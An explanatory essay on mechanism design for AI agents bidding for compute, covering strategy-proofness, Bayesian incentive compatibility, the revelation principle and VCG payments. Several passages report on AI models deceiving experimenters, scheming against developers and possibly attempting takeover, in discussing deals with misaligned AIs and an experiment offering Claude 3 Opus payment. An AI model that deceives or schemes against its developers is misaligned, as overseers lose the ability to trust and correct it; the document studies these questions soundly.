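# Truthful reporting when AI agents trade resources: incentive compatibility, strategy-proofness, audits and penalties

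## AI agents that trade resources and what they are asked to report

An AI agent is a program, today usually a language model with tools attached, that pursues a goal over many steps and uses resources such as processor time, data and money. When agents with different goals want the same resource, whoever controls it has to choose among them, and a good choice depends on information that only the agents have. Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies rules for such choices. Researchers in this field assume that participants will report whatever serves their own goals, and look for rules that still lead to good decisions.

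Suppose an operator has one block of compute, such as a night on a cluster of processors. Agent A values it at 10 credits, the currency the agents pay in, while B values it at 7 and C at 4. The operator doesn't know these values, so it asks each agent to report its own. If it promises the block free to whichever agent reports the highest value, it learns nothing from the reports, because an agent loses nothing by exaggerating. B can claim 11, A can anticipate that and claim 50, and C can claim a million. Nisan uses the same giveaway in *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)* to show how easily participants can manipulate a rule under which the winner pays nothing.

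The *mechanism* is the operator's rule for turning the agents' reports into an allocation and, where there is money, payments. It binds the operator as well as the agents. An agent's *type* is what it knows privately, which for A is 10. Its *report* is what it tells the operator, whether true or false. The winner's *payoff* is its value minus its payment. If A gets the block for 7 credits, its payoff is 3, and B and C have payoffs of 0 because they neither win nor pay.

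An allocation is *efficient* when no other allocation has a higher total value. Here the only efficient allocation gives the block to A. The price does not affect efficiency, because every credit A pays goes to somebody else. A mechanism is *individually rational* if a truthful agent never does worse by taking part than by staying out. Selling to A at 7 is individually rational, but charging everybody an entry fee of 1 credit would not be, since B and C would pay and get nothing. *Budget balance* means that the payments sum to zero, so the operator neither subsidises the trade nor keeps money. The sale at 7 is not budget balanced, because the operator keeps the 7 credits. The operator could pass them on to B and C, but if B's report affected the price, B would then have a reason to push the price up.

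Charging the winner a price does not by itself make agents report truthfully. If the winner pays the amount it reported, A gains nothing by reporting its true value of 10, because it then pays 10. It does better to report less, and how much less depends on its guess about its rivals. If A wrongly believes that nobody else values the block above 4, it may report 5. B then wins with a report of 6, and the total value falls from 10 to 7. Varian (1995), in *Economic Mechanism Design for Computerized Agents*, describes the same problem with two bidders.

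### Preferences and effects

When A reports 10, it states a preference, that the block is worth 10 to it. Operators sometimes need a report about an effect instead. Suppose C maintains a database that A's job would slow down, and C reports that running the job would reduce the value of C's goal by 2. Economists call this an externality, an effect of a decision on the goals of an agent other than the one that receives the resource. An efficient decision has to count it. Giving A the block now yields a total of 10 − 2 = 8, while giving it to B yields 7 because B's job doesn't affect the database, so A should get the block.

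If C claims a cost of 4, the operator computes 10 − 4 = 6 and gives the block to B. The total is then 7, although 8 was possible. C avoids a loss of 2 without paying anything.

The textbook auction cannot represent C's complaint, because in Nisan's model an agent's payoff is 0 whenever another agent wins. Varian's more general model can represent C's loss of 2, because it lets each participant's utility depend on what everyone receives. Getting C to report that loss truthfully is harder. An agent that overstates how much it values a block risks paying more than the block is worth to it, and a well-chosen payment rule uses that risk to encourage truthful reports. But C's claim is about A's job, so C receives no block that the operator could charge for in the ordinary way. C cannot avoid the loss by staying out, since A's job slows the database whether or not C takes part. C also has to know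 what A's job will do, which A probably knows better.

A finds out what the block was worth by using it, but C can only forecast the slowdown, which may show up weeks after the operator has decided. By then, an honest forecast that went wrong looks just like a lie. C's exaggerations are hardest to check when they work, because if the operator believes C and turns A away, A's job never runs and there is no direct evidence of the slowdown it would have caused.

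Designers could plausibly prevent such effects among programs whose goals concern only their own inputs and outputs. *Markets and Computation*, an early proposal to let software objects buy and sell processor time and storage, says that computers differ from societies in that activities inside a computational system need not affect objects that have not consented. This is much less plausible for agents with goals about the outside world, or about a database they share. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) count externalities among the "bads" that a market of AI agents may have to distribute, such as the carbon footprint of running the agents and the local consequences of what they do for their users.

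### Why the reports are in credits

Comparing A's 10 with B's 7 requires a common unit, which utilities do not have. A utility function represents how an agent ranks its options and gambles among them. Multiplying all of A's utilities by a hundred would not change A's choices, so A's behaviour cannot show whether the block is worth 10 or 1,000 to it on a scale shared with B. An operator that added up raw utilities would be adding numbers whose scale each agent could choose.

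Credits avoid this problem by measuring what an agent would give up. If A values the block at 10, it would be equally content with the block or with 10 more credits. Nisan calls money a "yardstick" for how much a participant prefers one outcome to another, adds that participants can transfer it, and says that the existence of money with these properties is an assumption. In the standard model, an agent's utility is its value for the outcome plus the credits it receives, so one more credit adds the same utility for a rich agent as for a poor one.

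That assumption includes an unstated judgement about who should have how much. If B starts with 5 credits, it cannot pay 7, however much its job matters. Even when budgets do not limit what agents can offer, the number measures only what an agent would pay. Whether the agent that would pay most should get the block depends on how the credits came to be distributed.

Payments also work only on agents that care about credits. Suppose A's sole goal is to finish one job tonight, and it has no use for leftover credits. A will then report as much as it can pay, and the operator has the same problem as with the giveaway, limited only by A's balance. There is little evidence so far on whether current AI systems respond to payment. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes an experiment by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, and Kyle Fish, who works on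 model welfare at the AI company Anthropic. They let the model Claude 3 Opus object to tasks it did not want to do, in some versions with a donation of up to $4,000 to causes of its choice, and looked at whether it still deceived the experimenters. The model took the deal more than 75 percent of the time when they offered one, but the money changed its behaviour no more than the chance to take its objection to Fish directly. The experiment tested only one model, now an old one, and a donation to charity is quite different from a budget that an agent spends on its own work. Still, an operator would be wise to test whether credits change what its agents do before relying on them to keep reports honest.

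Agents will also differ in what they accept as payment. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* notes that an AI with short-sighted aims may prefer something it can consume now, an ambitious one may prefer resources that bring lasting influence, and one that expects its money to be confiscated will place little value on money. A commenter on that post suggested converting every offer into a monetary equivalent, so that an AI could negotiate in money regardless of its objective. That would supply the common unit and keep the objective private, provided the AI could turn the money into what it wanted.

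### Where the problem arises

The most direct setting is a market in which agents bid for shared computing resources. Tomašev and colleagues propose giving each user the same initial amount of an agent currency, which the user's agent then spends on processor time, access to proprietary data or priority slots. They take the idea from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who considered a division fair if nobody would prefer another person's bundle and leftover currency to their own. The bids should "ideally" reflect how strongly users want things, but they don't specify what would make agents bid that way. The same problem arises in their example of two personal assistants seeking the same holiday accommodation, where one gives way and the other compensates it. An assistant that expects compensation has an incentive to overstate how much its user wanted the room. Tomašev and colleagues also worry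 that more capable agents will bid more cleverly, which would undermine the equality created by the initial amounts. A rule that made the truthful bid the best one would remove part of that advantage, because agents would have less to work out when choosing a bid.

*Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (2026) examines a market in which AI agents bid to answer users' prompts. Each agent bases its bid on its expected reward minus the cost of running its model. The winner pays its own bid, which makes the auction simple and transparent but gives agents a reason to misreport their values, so a prompt may go to the wrong agent. The resulting loss shrinks toward zero when several agents usually value a prompt at close to the best achievable total, as happens when cheap copies of the best models perform nearly as well. When the agents' values are close to independent of one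 another once the prompt is known, the auction is guaranteed a share of the best total that approaches 1 − 1/e², or about 86 percent.

Scarcity can make lying more profitable. *Agentic Service Markets Across the Computing Continuum* simulates a market for computing services in which prices adjust step by step toward a balance of supply and demand, while one agent at a time misreports its values. The profitable lie was most often an exaggeration of 10 to 30 percent. On one network layout, the share of runs with a profitable lie rose from 4 percent at full capacity to 94 percent at a tenth of capacity, but on another layout lying was never profitable. Agents may also report more than a number. In *Diagon* (2026), a testbed for labour markets among AI agents, agents cannot carry out their own tasks and must hire others, who submit a price and a written proposal.

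*Making deals with early schemers*, by Julian Stastny and two colleagues, suggests that developers pay an AI whose goals differ from theirs to reveal its misalignment and cooperate. The proposal concerns AIs that conspire against their developers but have no reasonable chance of taking over, and so may lack better options. Here the AI's type includes what it wants and what it could achieve without a deal. Both are hard to check from outside, and an AI that knows its answer will determine its pay has a reason to distort it. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* separates goods that developers can verify at once, such as some evidence of past sabotage, from those they can verify only in retrospect, such as the AI's refraining from a takeover. C's claim about the database raises the same difficulty as the second kind. Paying for reports can also cause the behavior being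 reported. Transformer gives the example of an offer of $5,000 for each piece of evidence of past scheming, which an AI might take as a reason to scheme and save the evidence.

The bargaining agents may also be parts of one system. Some theorists of agency describe a single mind as a coalition of subagents with their own goals. The coalition could maximise a weighted average of their utilities, but it can often learn those utilities only by asking, and a subagent can shift the average in its favour by overstating its stake. Researchers have built small systems of interacting agents, such as the one in *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026), where language-model agents bid for successive steps of a task. The paper draws on an earlier result that an agent does best to bid its true value when the winner pays the second-highest bid and each agent considers only the immediate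 transaction. An agent that looked several steps ahead might have reason to bid differently.

### Varian's case for software agents

At a 1995 workshop on electronic commerce, Varian asked whether this theory suits software. Critics had long complained that game theory assumes people can calculate more than they really can. Varian replied that such "hyper-rationality" might be an appropriate model for software agents, which presumably have much more computational power than people, and that mechanism design might find its most practical use among them. He was writing long before language models, whose bids result from training and prompting and need not follow from an explicit calculation of the best strategy. His argument is a reason to try the theory on language models, but experiments are needed to determine how well it fits.

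Varian attached a caveat about privacy. To buy well, an agent has to know the most its owner would pay. A seller that learns this number can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer just below it and keep nearly all the gain, so an operator that could read A's 10 would offer the block at 9.99. People can usually keep such numbers to themselves, but a program's memory may leak them, and Varian notes that a seller can also estimate them from records of past purchases. A seller's agent has a similar weakness. If it accepts any offer above its secret minimum, a buyer can start at zero and raise its offer in small steps until the agent accepts.

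Varian proposed choosing a mechanism in which each agent does best by revealing its true value, whatever the others do, so A has no need to hide its value of 10. This holds only as long as the operator keeps to the rule. Once A has reported 10, an operator that is free to change the price can charge A 9.99, and one that keeps the record can use it in a later sale.

The agents' reports must also be binding. Varian describes a 1993 Australian auction of satellite-television licences in which a company called Ucom won one licence with a bid of A$212 million and then defaulted. Ucom had also made the next-highest bid, and defaulted on that as well. After several more defaults, it paid A$117 million. The high bids had secured Ucom first claim on the licence, and abandoning them evidently cost it less than the A$95 million it saved.

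## The difference between incentive compatibility and strategy-proofness

Varian asked for a mechanism in which an agent does best by telling the truth whatever the other agents do. A mechanism with this property is *strategy-proof*. Economists also use weaker properties, under which telling the truth is best only if the others are truthful too, or only on average over the values the others might have. All of these properties are called *incentive compatible*, so the term is ambiguous unless the assumptions about the other agents are stated.

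### The definitions

An agent has true type t and can send any report r. The other agents have types T and send reports R. Together, the reports determine who gets what and who pays, and the agent's payoff u(r, R) is the value of that result given its true type. Each definition compares the payoff from reporting t with the payoff from any other report, and the inequality must hold for every agent and every type t it might have.

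| Name | Inequality, for every false report r | What the others do |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy-proof (dominant-strategy incentive compatible) | u(t, R) ≥ u(r, R) for every R | They may report anything |
| Ex post incentive compatible | u(t, T) ≥ u(r, T) for every T | They are truthful, and their types may be anything |
| Bayesian incentive compatible | E[u(t, T)] ≥ E[u(r, T)] | They are truthful, and the agent has correct beliefs about their types |

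E is the average over T, weighted by how likely the agent thinks each T is. A strategy-proof mechanism is ex post incentive compatible, because truthful reports are among the reports the others might send. An ex post incentive compatible mechanism is Bayesian incentive compatible, because an inequality that holds for every T also holds on average.

Ex post incentive compatibility and strategy-proofness differ only when an agent's payoff depends on what the others know. Suppose A and B want the same dataset and each has inspected a different half of it. A privately estimates its quality as a and B as b, and the dataset is worth a + b/2 to A and b + a/2 to B. The operator gives it to the agent that reports the higher estimate and charges that agent one and a half times the other's report. If B is truthful, A's payoff from winning is a + b/2 − 3b/2 = a − b. This is positive exactly when a is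 greater than b, so A should be truthful too. But suppose B's estimate is 0.8 and it reports 0.4, while A's estimate is 0.3. A loses if it reports honestly, but if it reported 0.5 it would get a dataset worth 0.7 for a price of 0.6. The same problem arises with C's complaint about its database if A knows better than C what A's job will do.

The difference disappears when values are private, meaning that each agent's value for an outcome depends only on its own type. B's report can still affect A's outcome, but it makes no difference to A whether the report is true. Any report B could send would be truthful for some type of B, so if honesty is A's best choice whenever B is truthful, whatever B's type, it is also A's best choice when B lies.

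A mechanism is *ε-incentive compatible* if no false report gains an agent more than ε over the truth. The inequality for strategy-proofness becomes u(t, R) ≥ u(r, R) − ε. The other two inequalities can be relaxed in the same way, so anyone who calls a mechanism "approximately incentive compatible" has to specify which one is relaxed. The ε is measured in credits, and 1 credit is a lot for a block worth 10 but very little for one worth 10,000. It limits only the gain from lying, so an agent may still misstate its value wildly if doing so changes its payoff by less than ε.

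Many computer scientists write "incentive compatible" when they mean strategy-proof. Nisan defines the term that way, with an inequality that must hold for every combination of the others' values. *Agentic Service Markets Across the Computing Continuum* uses the phrase "efficient incentive-compatible clearing" in its abstract, but the result in the body of the paper is that truthful bidding is a dominant strategy under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule, which generalises the second-price auction. An economist who read the phrase in the Bayesian sense would underestimate the result. Mistaking a Bayesian guarantee for strategy-proofness is more dangerous, because an operator might then run the mechanism among agents that can see one another's bids.

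### An auction that is truthful only on average

Two agents compete for one block of compute. Each agent's value for the block is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, and one agent's value gives no information about the other's. The agent with the higher report wins the block and pays half of what it reported.

Suppose B is truthful and A, whose value is v, reports r. A wins when B's value is below r, which happens with probability r, and gains v − r/2 when it wins. Its expected payoff is (v − r/2)·r = vr − r²/2. The slope is v − r, which is positive when r is below v and negative when r is above v, so A's best report is r = v. The same calculation applies to B. Each agent therefore does best, on average, by reporting truthfully when the other does, so truthful reporting is a Bayesian equilibrium.

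Now suppose A's value is 0.8 and A knows that B will report 0.2. If A reports honestly, it wins, pays 0.40 and has a payoff of 0.40. If A reports just above 0.2, it still wins but pays about 0.10, and its payoff rises to about 0.70. So the auction is not strategy-proof, although it is Bayesian incentive compatible.

The second-price rule fixes this. The higher report still wins, but the winner pays the other agent's report. If B reports 0.20, A pays 0.20 whether it reports 0.80 or 0.21, so reporting a lower value saves it nothing, and reporting below 0.20 would forfeit a payoff of 0.60. If B reports 0.90, an honest A loses, and A could win only by paying 0.90 for something worth 0.80. In both cases, A gains nothing from knowing B's report.

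An agent that knows only the distribution of values has no reason to prefer one auction to the other. Under the second-price rule, an honest winner with value v pays v/2 on average, because the losing rival's value is uniform between 0 and v. The half-price rule always charges that winner v/2. An honest agent's expected payoff is therefore v²/2 in both auctions, or 0.32 when v is 0.8. But the half-price rule charges the average of the second-price payments instead of a price that depends on the actual rival, so A can exploit it once A learns something about that rival.

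The ε a mechanism needs also depends on which inequality ε relaxes. The half-price auction needs no ε to be Bayesian incentive compatible, but it needs an ε of 0.5, half of the largest possible value, to be strategy-proof. This is because an agent with value 1 that faces a report near 0 pays 0.50 if it reports honestly and could have paid almost nothing with a lower report.

Small lies reduce an agent's payoff only slightly in either auction. If the other agent is truthful, reporting r instead of v lowers an agent's expected payoff by (v − r)²/2 in both auctions, so a report that is off by 0.1 lowers it by 0.005. A careless agent, or one with a small outside reason to misreport, could easily be off by that much, even though the truth is strictly its best report.

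### The revelation principle

The half-price auction is derived from a more familiar auction, in which the winner pays its whole report. Suppose that B reports half its value in the familiar auction. Then A wins with a report r, up to one half, when B's value is below 2r, so A's expected payoff is (v − r)·2r, where v is A's value. This is largest at r = v/2, so it is an equilibrium for both agents to report half their values. In the half-price auction, the operator asks for the true values and does the halving itself, so neither agent gains by misreporting if the other reports truthfully.

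The same trick works on any mechanism with an equilibrium, and economists call the general result the *revelation principle*. It has two versions:

- If a mechanism gives every agent a dominant strategy, then some strategy-proof mechanism that asks agents only for their types produces the same outcomes.
- If a mechanism has a Bayesian equilibrium, then some Bayesian incentive compatible mechanism that asks agents only for their types produces the same outcomes when they are truthful.

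To prove the Bayesian version, let s(t) be the message that an agent of type t sends in the equilibrium of the original mechanism. In the new mechanism, the operator asks each agent for its type, works out the message s(r) for each report r, and runs the original mechanism on those messages. Suppose an agent of type t could gain by reporting r when the others are truthful. Then in the original mechanism it could gain by sending s(r) instead of s(t) while the others send their equilibrium messages, which contradicts the assumption that s is an equilibrium. The same argument proves the dominant-strategy version, with "whatever the others send" in place of "while the others send their equilibrium messages".

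The revelation principle lets designers consider only truthful mechanisms when they want to know whether a given result can be reached in equilibrium. If no truthful mechanism can reach it, no auction, negotiation protocol or other exchange of messages can either.

The principle guarantees that truthful reporting is an equilibrium of the new mechanism, but there may be others. Even the second-price auction has bad equilibria. Suppose B always reports 1 and A always reports 0. B wins every time and pays nothing. A could win only by also reporting 1 and paying 1, which is at least as much as the block can be worth to it, so A has no reason to change its report, and neither does B. If A's value is 0.8 and B's is 0.2, the total value is 0.2 when it could have been 0.8. A would neither gain nor lose by reporting honestly. Designers who want to rule out such outcomes look for *full implementation*,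 which requires every equilibrium of the mechanism to give the intended result.

The Bayesian version also requires the operator to know the strategies it carries out for the agents, and these depend on the distribution of types. With uniform values, the winner should pay half its report when there are two agents and two thirds when there are three. If the operator keeps the half-price rule when a third agent joins, and the other two are truthful, an agent that reports r wins with probability r². Its expected payoff (v − r/2)·r² is largest at r = 4v/3, so an agent with a value of 0.6 should report 0.8. The second-price rule needs no adjustment, because honesty is best for any number of rivals with any values. In some kinds of repeated trade, the revelation principle also doesn't help a designer.

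### What happens when beliefs are wrong

Agents can safely report the truth under a Bayesian mechanism only if their beliefs about each other match the ones the operator used to design it. Suppose A in the half-price auction thinks B is probably a weak rival, and puts the chance that B's value is below x at √x instead of x. A's expected payoff is then (v − r/2)·√r, which is largest at r = 2v/3. With a value of 0.6, A reports 0.4. If B's value is 0.5 and B reports it honestly, B wins and the total value falls from 0.6 to 0.5. A acts on its own belief, so its report is the same whether A or the operator has the distribution wrong.

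AI agents may be better than average at learning about one another. Besides using the leaks and trading records that Varian warned about, an agent could run a copy of its rival's underlying model and see how it bids. Suppose A in the half-price auction has a value of 0.8 and sees B's honest report before sending its own. A can then always bid slightly more than B and pay about half of B's report, which raises A's expected payoff from 0.32 to 0.55. A also wins when B's value is above 0.8, so the block goes to the wrong agent a fifth of the time. Once B learns that A can see its report, B has no reason to stay honest either. Under the second-price rule, A would gain nothing by seeing B's report.

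Economists had this worry long before such agents existed. Robert Wilson complained in 1987 that game theorists assume too much common knowledge, such as "one agent's probability assessment about another's preferences or information". He expected the theory to approximate reality only if theorists repeatedly weakened these assumptions. In *An Introduction into Robust Mechanism Design*, Bergemann and Morris (2012) trace a gap between theory and practice to the same assumptions. Mechanisms that are optimal in theory are often too sensitive to details the designer doesn't know, so practitioners choose simpler rules that look worse in theory. Bergemann and Morris wanted to derive those simpler rules from a better description of the designer's problem.

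Their earlier paper *Robust Mechanism Design* contains the central result. Suppose an operator wants truth to be an equilibrium whatever the agents believe about one another, including about one another's beliefs. If the operator has a single intended outcome for each combination of types, or can use money with no restriction on payments, this requirement is exactly as demanding as ex post incentive compatibility. With private values, it is therefore as demanding as strategy-proofness. To see why, suppose A is certain that B's value is 0.2. A then has no other values to average over, so the Bayesian inequality for that belief is the ex post inequality at 0.2. The same argument applies to every other value B could have, so requiring truth to be an equilibrium under all beliefs includes every ex post inequality. The equivalence can fail when payments have to sum to zero. In some of those settings,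 an operator can achieve its goal under all beliefs without an ex post incentive compatible mechanism.

An operator that knows less might be expected to ask agents more questions, such as what they believe about their rivals and what they think their rivals believe about them, and adjust the prices accordingly. *Foundations of Dominant Strategy Mechanisms* (Ely and Chung, 2004) considers this objection for a seller that wants to maximize revenue. The seller is confident about the distribution of the bidders' values, perhaps from past auctions, but has no reliable information about the bidders' beliefs. A strategy-proof auction brings the seller the same expected revenue whatever those beliefs are, while a more complicated auction may earn more under some beliefs and less under others.

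Ely and Chung prove that, under a standard condition on the distribution of values, there is a pattern of bidders' beliefs at which no other auction earns more than the best strategy-proof one. A seller that plans for the worst case, or that expects this pattern, can therefore justify using the strategy-proof auction. With two bidders who each have two possible values, the condition holds as long as each bidder's low value is below the other's high value. Ely and Chung also construct an example where the condition fails and no seller maximising expected revenue would choose a strategy-proof auction, whatever it believed about the bidders' beliefs. Their result supports strategy-proofness in many auctions but not all, and it concerns revenue, which may not matter to an operator that only wants an efficient allocation.

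Strategy-proofness also means that agents don't need to find out about their rivals. They still have to recognise that honesty is best, and economists have defined a stricter property, obvious strategy-proofness, for participants who may fail to see this.

### What strategy-proofness rules out

Without payments, strategy-proofness is usually too strong a requirement. Suppose five agents must choose one of three layouts, X, Y or Z, for a shared database. Two rank X first, two rank Y first, and the fifth ranks Z first, Y second and X last. If the layout with the most first places wins and ties between X and Y go to X, then X wins. The fifth agent can get Y instead by pretending to rank it first.

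The *Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem*, which Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s, shows that no better way of counting votes would remove the problem. It applies to rules that pick exactly one alternative for every combination of the voters' rankings. *Strategic Manipulation in Voting* (Endriss, 2023) states that if there are at least three alternatives and each wins under some combination of rankings, then a strategy-proof rule must be a dictatorship, meaning that one voter's top choice wins whatever the others report.

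Each condition is necessary. With two alternatives and an odd number of voters, majority vote is strategy-proof and has no dictator. A rule that always picks X is also strategy-proof, but Y and Z can never win. Voters must also be free to hold any ranking, since a designer who could exclude some rankings in advance might find a strategy-proof rule for the rest.

Replacing the ballot with something richer, such as several rounds of bargaining, does not avoid the problem. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, proved a more general theorem about *game forms*, which specify the moves open to each player and the outcome of every combination of moves, but not what the players want. If a game form has at least three possible outcomes and gives every player a dominant strategy whatever their preferences, then it has a dictator. Vlek, in the lecture slides *Allan Gibbard*, defines a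 dictator as a player who has, for every outcome, a strategy that brings that outcome about no matter what the others do.

Adding randomness to the rule helps a little. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes That Mix Voting with Chance*, showed that every strategy-proof rule with a random element is a lottery over rules in which only one voter can affect the outcome and rules that allow only a fixed pair of alternatives. If the rule must also never pick an alternative when another would be better for somebody and worse for nobody, it must be a lottery over dictators. Picking one of the five agents at random and using its favourite layout is strategy-proof, and fair in a way, but it takes no account of how much the other four dislike the result.

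Using money is a much broader way around the theorem. An agent that cares about credits always prefers to pay less for the same allocation, and this preference alone rules out most of the rankings that the theorem requires. The second-price auction, for example, is strategy-proof, has many possible outcomes and has no dictator. If the agents don't care about credits, the operator faces the same problem as in the example with five agents and the database.

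Strategy-proofness can conflict with an operator's other goals, even where money is available. *Strategy-proofness in the Large* (Azevedo and Budish, 2016) collects several such results. When an auctioneer sells several different items and bidders care about combinations of them, the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule is the only mechanism that is both strategy-proof and efficient, and it has serious drawbacks. When an administrator assigns several courses to each student without money, the only strategy-proof rules that leave no mutually beneficial swaps are dictatorships, in which students take turns and the first to choose takes all the courses they want.

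### Settling for less

Strategy-proofness is also a strict standard. A mechanism fails it if one agent can gain even a thousandth of a credit by lying under one improbable combination of reports. Azevedo and Budish propose a weaker standard for markets with many participants. Suppose the other agents' reports are drawn independently from a distribution that gives every possible report a positive chance. A mechanism is *strategy-proof in the large* if, for every such distribution, truth is an agent's best report in the limit as the number of agents grows. In the version published in 2019, they describe this as requiring truth to be within ε of the best report once the market is large enough.

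The standard falls between Bayesian incentive compatibility and strategy-proofness. Truthful reporting has to serve an agent well only on average over the others' reports, and only in large markets. But this must hold for every distribution of those reports, whereas a Bayesian mechanism may work for just one. An agent with mistaken beliefs about its rivals therefore still has no reason to lie.

Suppose an operator sells many identical blocks of compute at a single price, set where demand meets supply. An agent that wants ten blocks can understate its demand for the tenth and so lower the price of the other nine. The auction is therefore not strategy-proof, but it is strategy-proof in the large, because in a large market one agent's effect on the price is nearly always negligible. There are exceptions even with thousands of bidders, since some finely balanced combinations of reports let a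 single agent move the price a great deal. The auction would therefore fail a requirement that bounded the gain from lying for every combination of reports.

If each winner pays its own report instead, a larger market doesn't remove the incentive to misreport. Suppose the lowest winning report is usually about 6 credits. An agent that values a block at 10 should report a little over 6, however many rivals it has, and that one statistic is all it needs to work this out. Azevedo and Budish classified well-known mechanisms by whether this kind of incentive persists in large markets, then compared the results with records of how people behave in them. The mechanisms with documented harmful misreporting, such as pay-as-bid auctions and several procedures for assigning schools or courses, all failed the weaker standard as well. The comparison covers only mechanisms that researchers happened to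 study, and people may be slower than software to find a profitable lie. Still, it suggests that the weaker standard identifies the failures that matter most in large markets.

Azevedo and Budish also show how to build such mechanisms. They start from a mechanism that has a Bayesian equilibrium for every distribution of types, and they require the equilibrium to change smoothly with the distribution. Agents report their types, and the operator computes the distribution of the reports and plays for each agent the equilibrium strategy that fits that distribution. The resulting mechanism is strategy-proof in the large and, in a large market, gives approximately the same outcomes as the original. The construction resembles the revelation principle but removes one of its main limitations, because the operator estimates the distribution from the reports and doesn't have to know it beforehand.

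In 2013, the Wharton business school replaced its system for assigning courses to MBA students with one that is strategy-proof in the large but not strategy-proof. The new system gives students budgets of artificial currency and finds prices at which the market for courses approximately clears. Wharton's training slides told students to report their true preferences because each of them was only one of 1,600 and could not influence the prices. According to Azevedo and Budish, the administrators had worried about how easily students could manipulate the old system, but were not concerned that the new one was not fully strategy-proof.

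That reassurance depends on having many participants who decide separately. A market for compute may have only three serious bidders. Or it may have a thousand agents, five hundred of them run by one company. If that company sets the bidding policy for all its agents, it can move the price even though no single agent can.

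## Payments that make the true value the best report

The second-price auction is strategy-proof, but it sells only one block. Operators often have to divide many resources among agents whose jobs need particular combinations. The *Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule*, or VCG, extends the second-price idea to any such decision, as long as the agents care about credits. William Vickrey published his version in 1961. Ausubel and Milgrom write in *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction* that economists largely ignored it for a decade. Edward Clarke generalised it in 1971, and Theodore Groves in 1973.

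### Deriving the rule

An operator that wants an efficient allocation tries to maximize total value, but each agent tries to maximize only its own payoff. The operator can remove this conflict by paying each agent the total value that the *other* agents report for the chosen allocation. If A, B and C honestly report that they value the single block at 10, 7 and 4, A gets the block and no payment, while B and C receive 10 credits each. Every agent's payoff is then 10, the same as the total value. If B claims 11 instead, it gets the block, which is worth 7 to it, and no payment, so its payoff falls to 7.

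This scheme is strategy-proof, but the operator pays out 20 credits to give away one block. The operator can recover the money by charging each agent an amount that the agent's own report cannot affect, because such a charge doesn't change which report is best. VCG sets the charge at the highest total value the others could have had if the agent had not taken part. A is charged 7, because B would have won, and gains 3 overall. B and C are each charged 10, which cancels the payment they receive.

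Together, the two steps make each agent pay the loss its presence causes the others. With two identical blocks and agents that want one each, A and B win and C gets nothing. If A had stayed away, C would have received a block it values at 4, so A pays 4. B pays 4 for the same reason.

To prove that the rule is strategy-proof in general, let v(x) be an agent's true value for allocation x, r(x) the value it reports, and S(x) the total value that the others report. The operator chooses the allocation x* that maximises r(x) + S(x). The agent pays M − S(x*), where M is the largest value S can take. Its payoff is therefore

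v(x*) + S(x*) − M.

The agent cannot affect M, so it wants the allocation x that maximises v(x) + S(x). The operator chooses the x that maximises r(x) + S(x). If the agent reports r = v, the two sums are the same, so the operator picks the allocation that is best for the agent, and no other report can do better. This holds whether or not the other agents report honestly.

An honest agent also cannot lose by taking part if it values every allocation at zero or more. The operator could always choose the allocation that gives the others M, so the maximum of v(x) + S(x) is at least M. Ng, Yang-Zhao and Cadogan-Cowper (2025) state this result with the same condition in *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning*. They want to use the rule to make learning agents pay for the harm they do to others, which depends on honest reports about that harm. The condition fails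 for an agent that gives up something it owns, and in two-sided trade VCG can leave the operator with a deficit.

### Why an agent's report never sets its own price

When B reports 7 and C reports 4, A can in effect either buy the block for 7 credits or pay nothing and get nothing. A's report only determines which of these options the operator gives it.

With private values, a mechanism is strategy-proof exactly when it has two features. The price of each outcome for an agent depends only on the other agents' reports, and the operator gives the agent the outcome that is best for it at those prices, according to its own report. If two reports gave an agent the same outcome at different prices, the agent would always send the cheaper one, whether or not it was true.

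The operator must set prices that make the agents' choices compatible. If it offers the only block to both A and B at 5, both will choose it. VCG prices avoid such conflicts because each agent's best option is part of the same efficient allocation, apart from ties, which the operator can break. *Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms* (Nisan and Ronen, 2011) describes VCG and its weighted variants as essentially the only general method known for building truthful mechanisms when an agent's type is more than a single number. The weighted variants maximise a weighted total of the agents' values instead of a plain total.

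### A simpler rule for agents that want one fixed bundle

Many compute jobs need a fixed bundle of resources and are worth nothing with less. When agents run such jobs, an operator can make the mechanism strategy-proof without finding the efficient allocation. The allocation rule must be *monotone*, meaning that a winning agent would still win if it reported a higher value or asked for less. The operator then charges each winner its *critical value*, the lowest value it could have reported and still won.

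Suppose a cluster has 10 processors. A small job needs 4 of them and is worth 20 credits to its agent, or 5 per processor. A large job needs all 10 and is worth 40, or 4 per processor. The operator accepts jobs in order of reported value per processor, as long as they fit, so the small job wins. It would have won with any report above 16, so its agent pays 16 and has a payoff of 4.

The critical value doesn't depend on the value the agent reports. An honest report wins if the agent's true value is above this price and loses if it is below, which is what the agent wants in either case. The agent could also lie about the size of its job. If it claims to need 5 processors, it must beat the large job's 4 credits per processor on all 5, so its price rises to 20 credits. If it claims to need only 3, the price falls to 12, but the job can't run.

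Monotonicity is necessary as well as sufficient when losers pay nothing. Suppose an agent would win if it reported 5 but lose if it reported 8. The price of winning must be fixed, and it can't be above 5, or an honest agent with a value of 5 would regret winning. But then an agent with a value of 8 would gain by reporting 5, so no price can make the truth a best report for both.

The operator in this example gives up a lot of value, since the large job was worth 40 and the small one only 20. Better allocation rules exist, but someone has to find one that is also monotone. Dehghan, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Strategyproof Deep Reinforcement Learning for Online Resource Allocation*, train a neural network to find such a rule for jobs that arrive one at a time. Each agent reports its job's value, its duration and how much of each resource it needs. The provider must accept or reject the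 job immediately, without knowing what will arrive later.

The network estimates how much more total value the provider will get by accepting the job than by rejecting it, and the provider accepts if the difference is zero or more. Dehghan and colleagues build monotonicity into the network's structure, so a higher reported value can never hurt an agent, however training shapes the rule. They reverse the scales for duration and resource needs so that a higher number always favours the job, and they force every weight on a reported number to be positive. The network then combines these inputs through smoothed maximum and minimum functions, which preserve the direction of each effect. Other inputs, such as the time and how busy each resource is, can push the decision either way.

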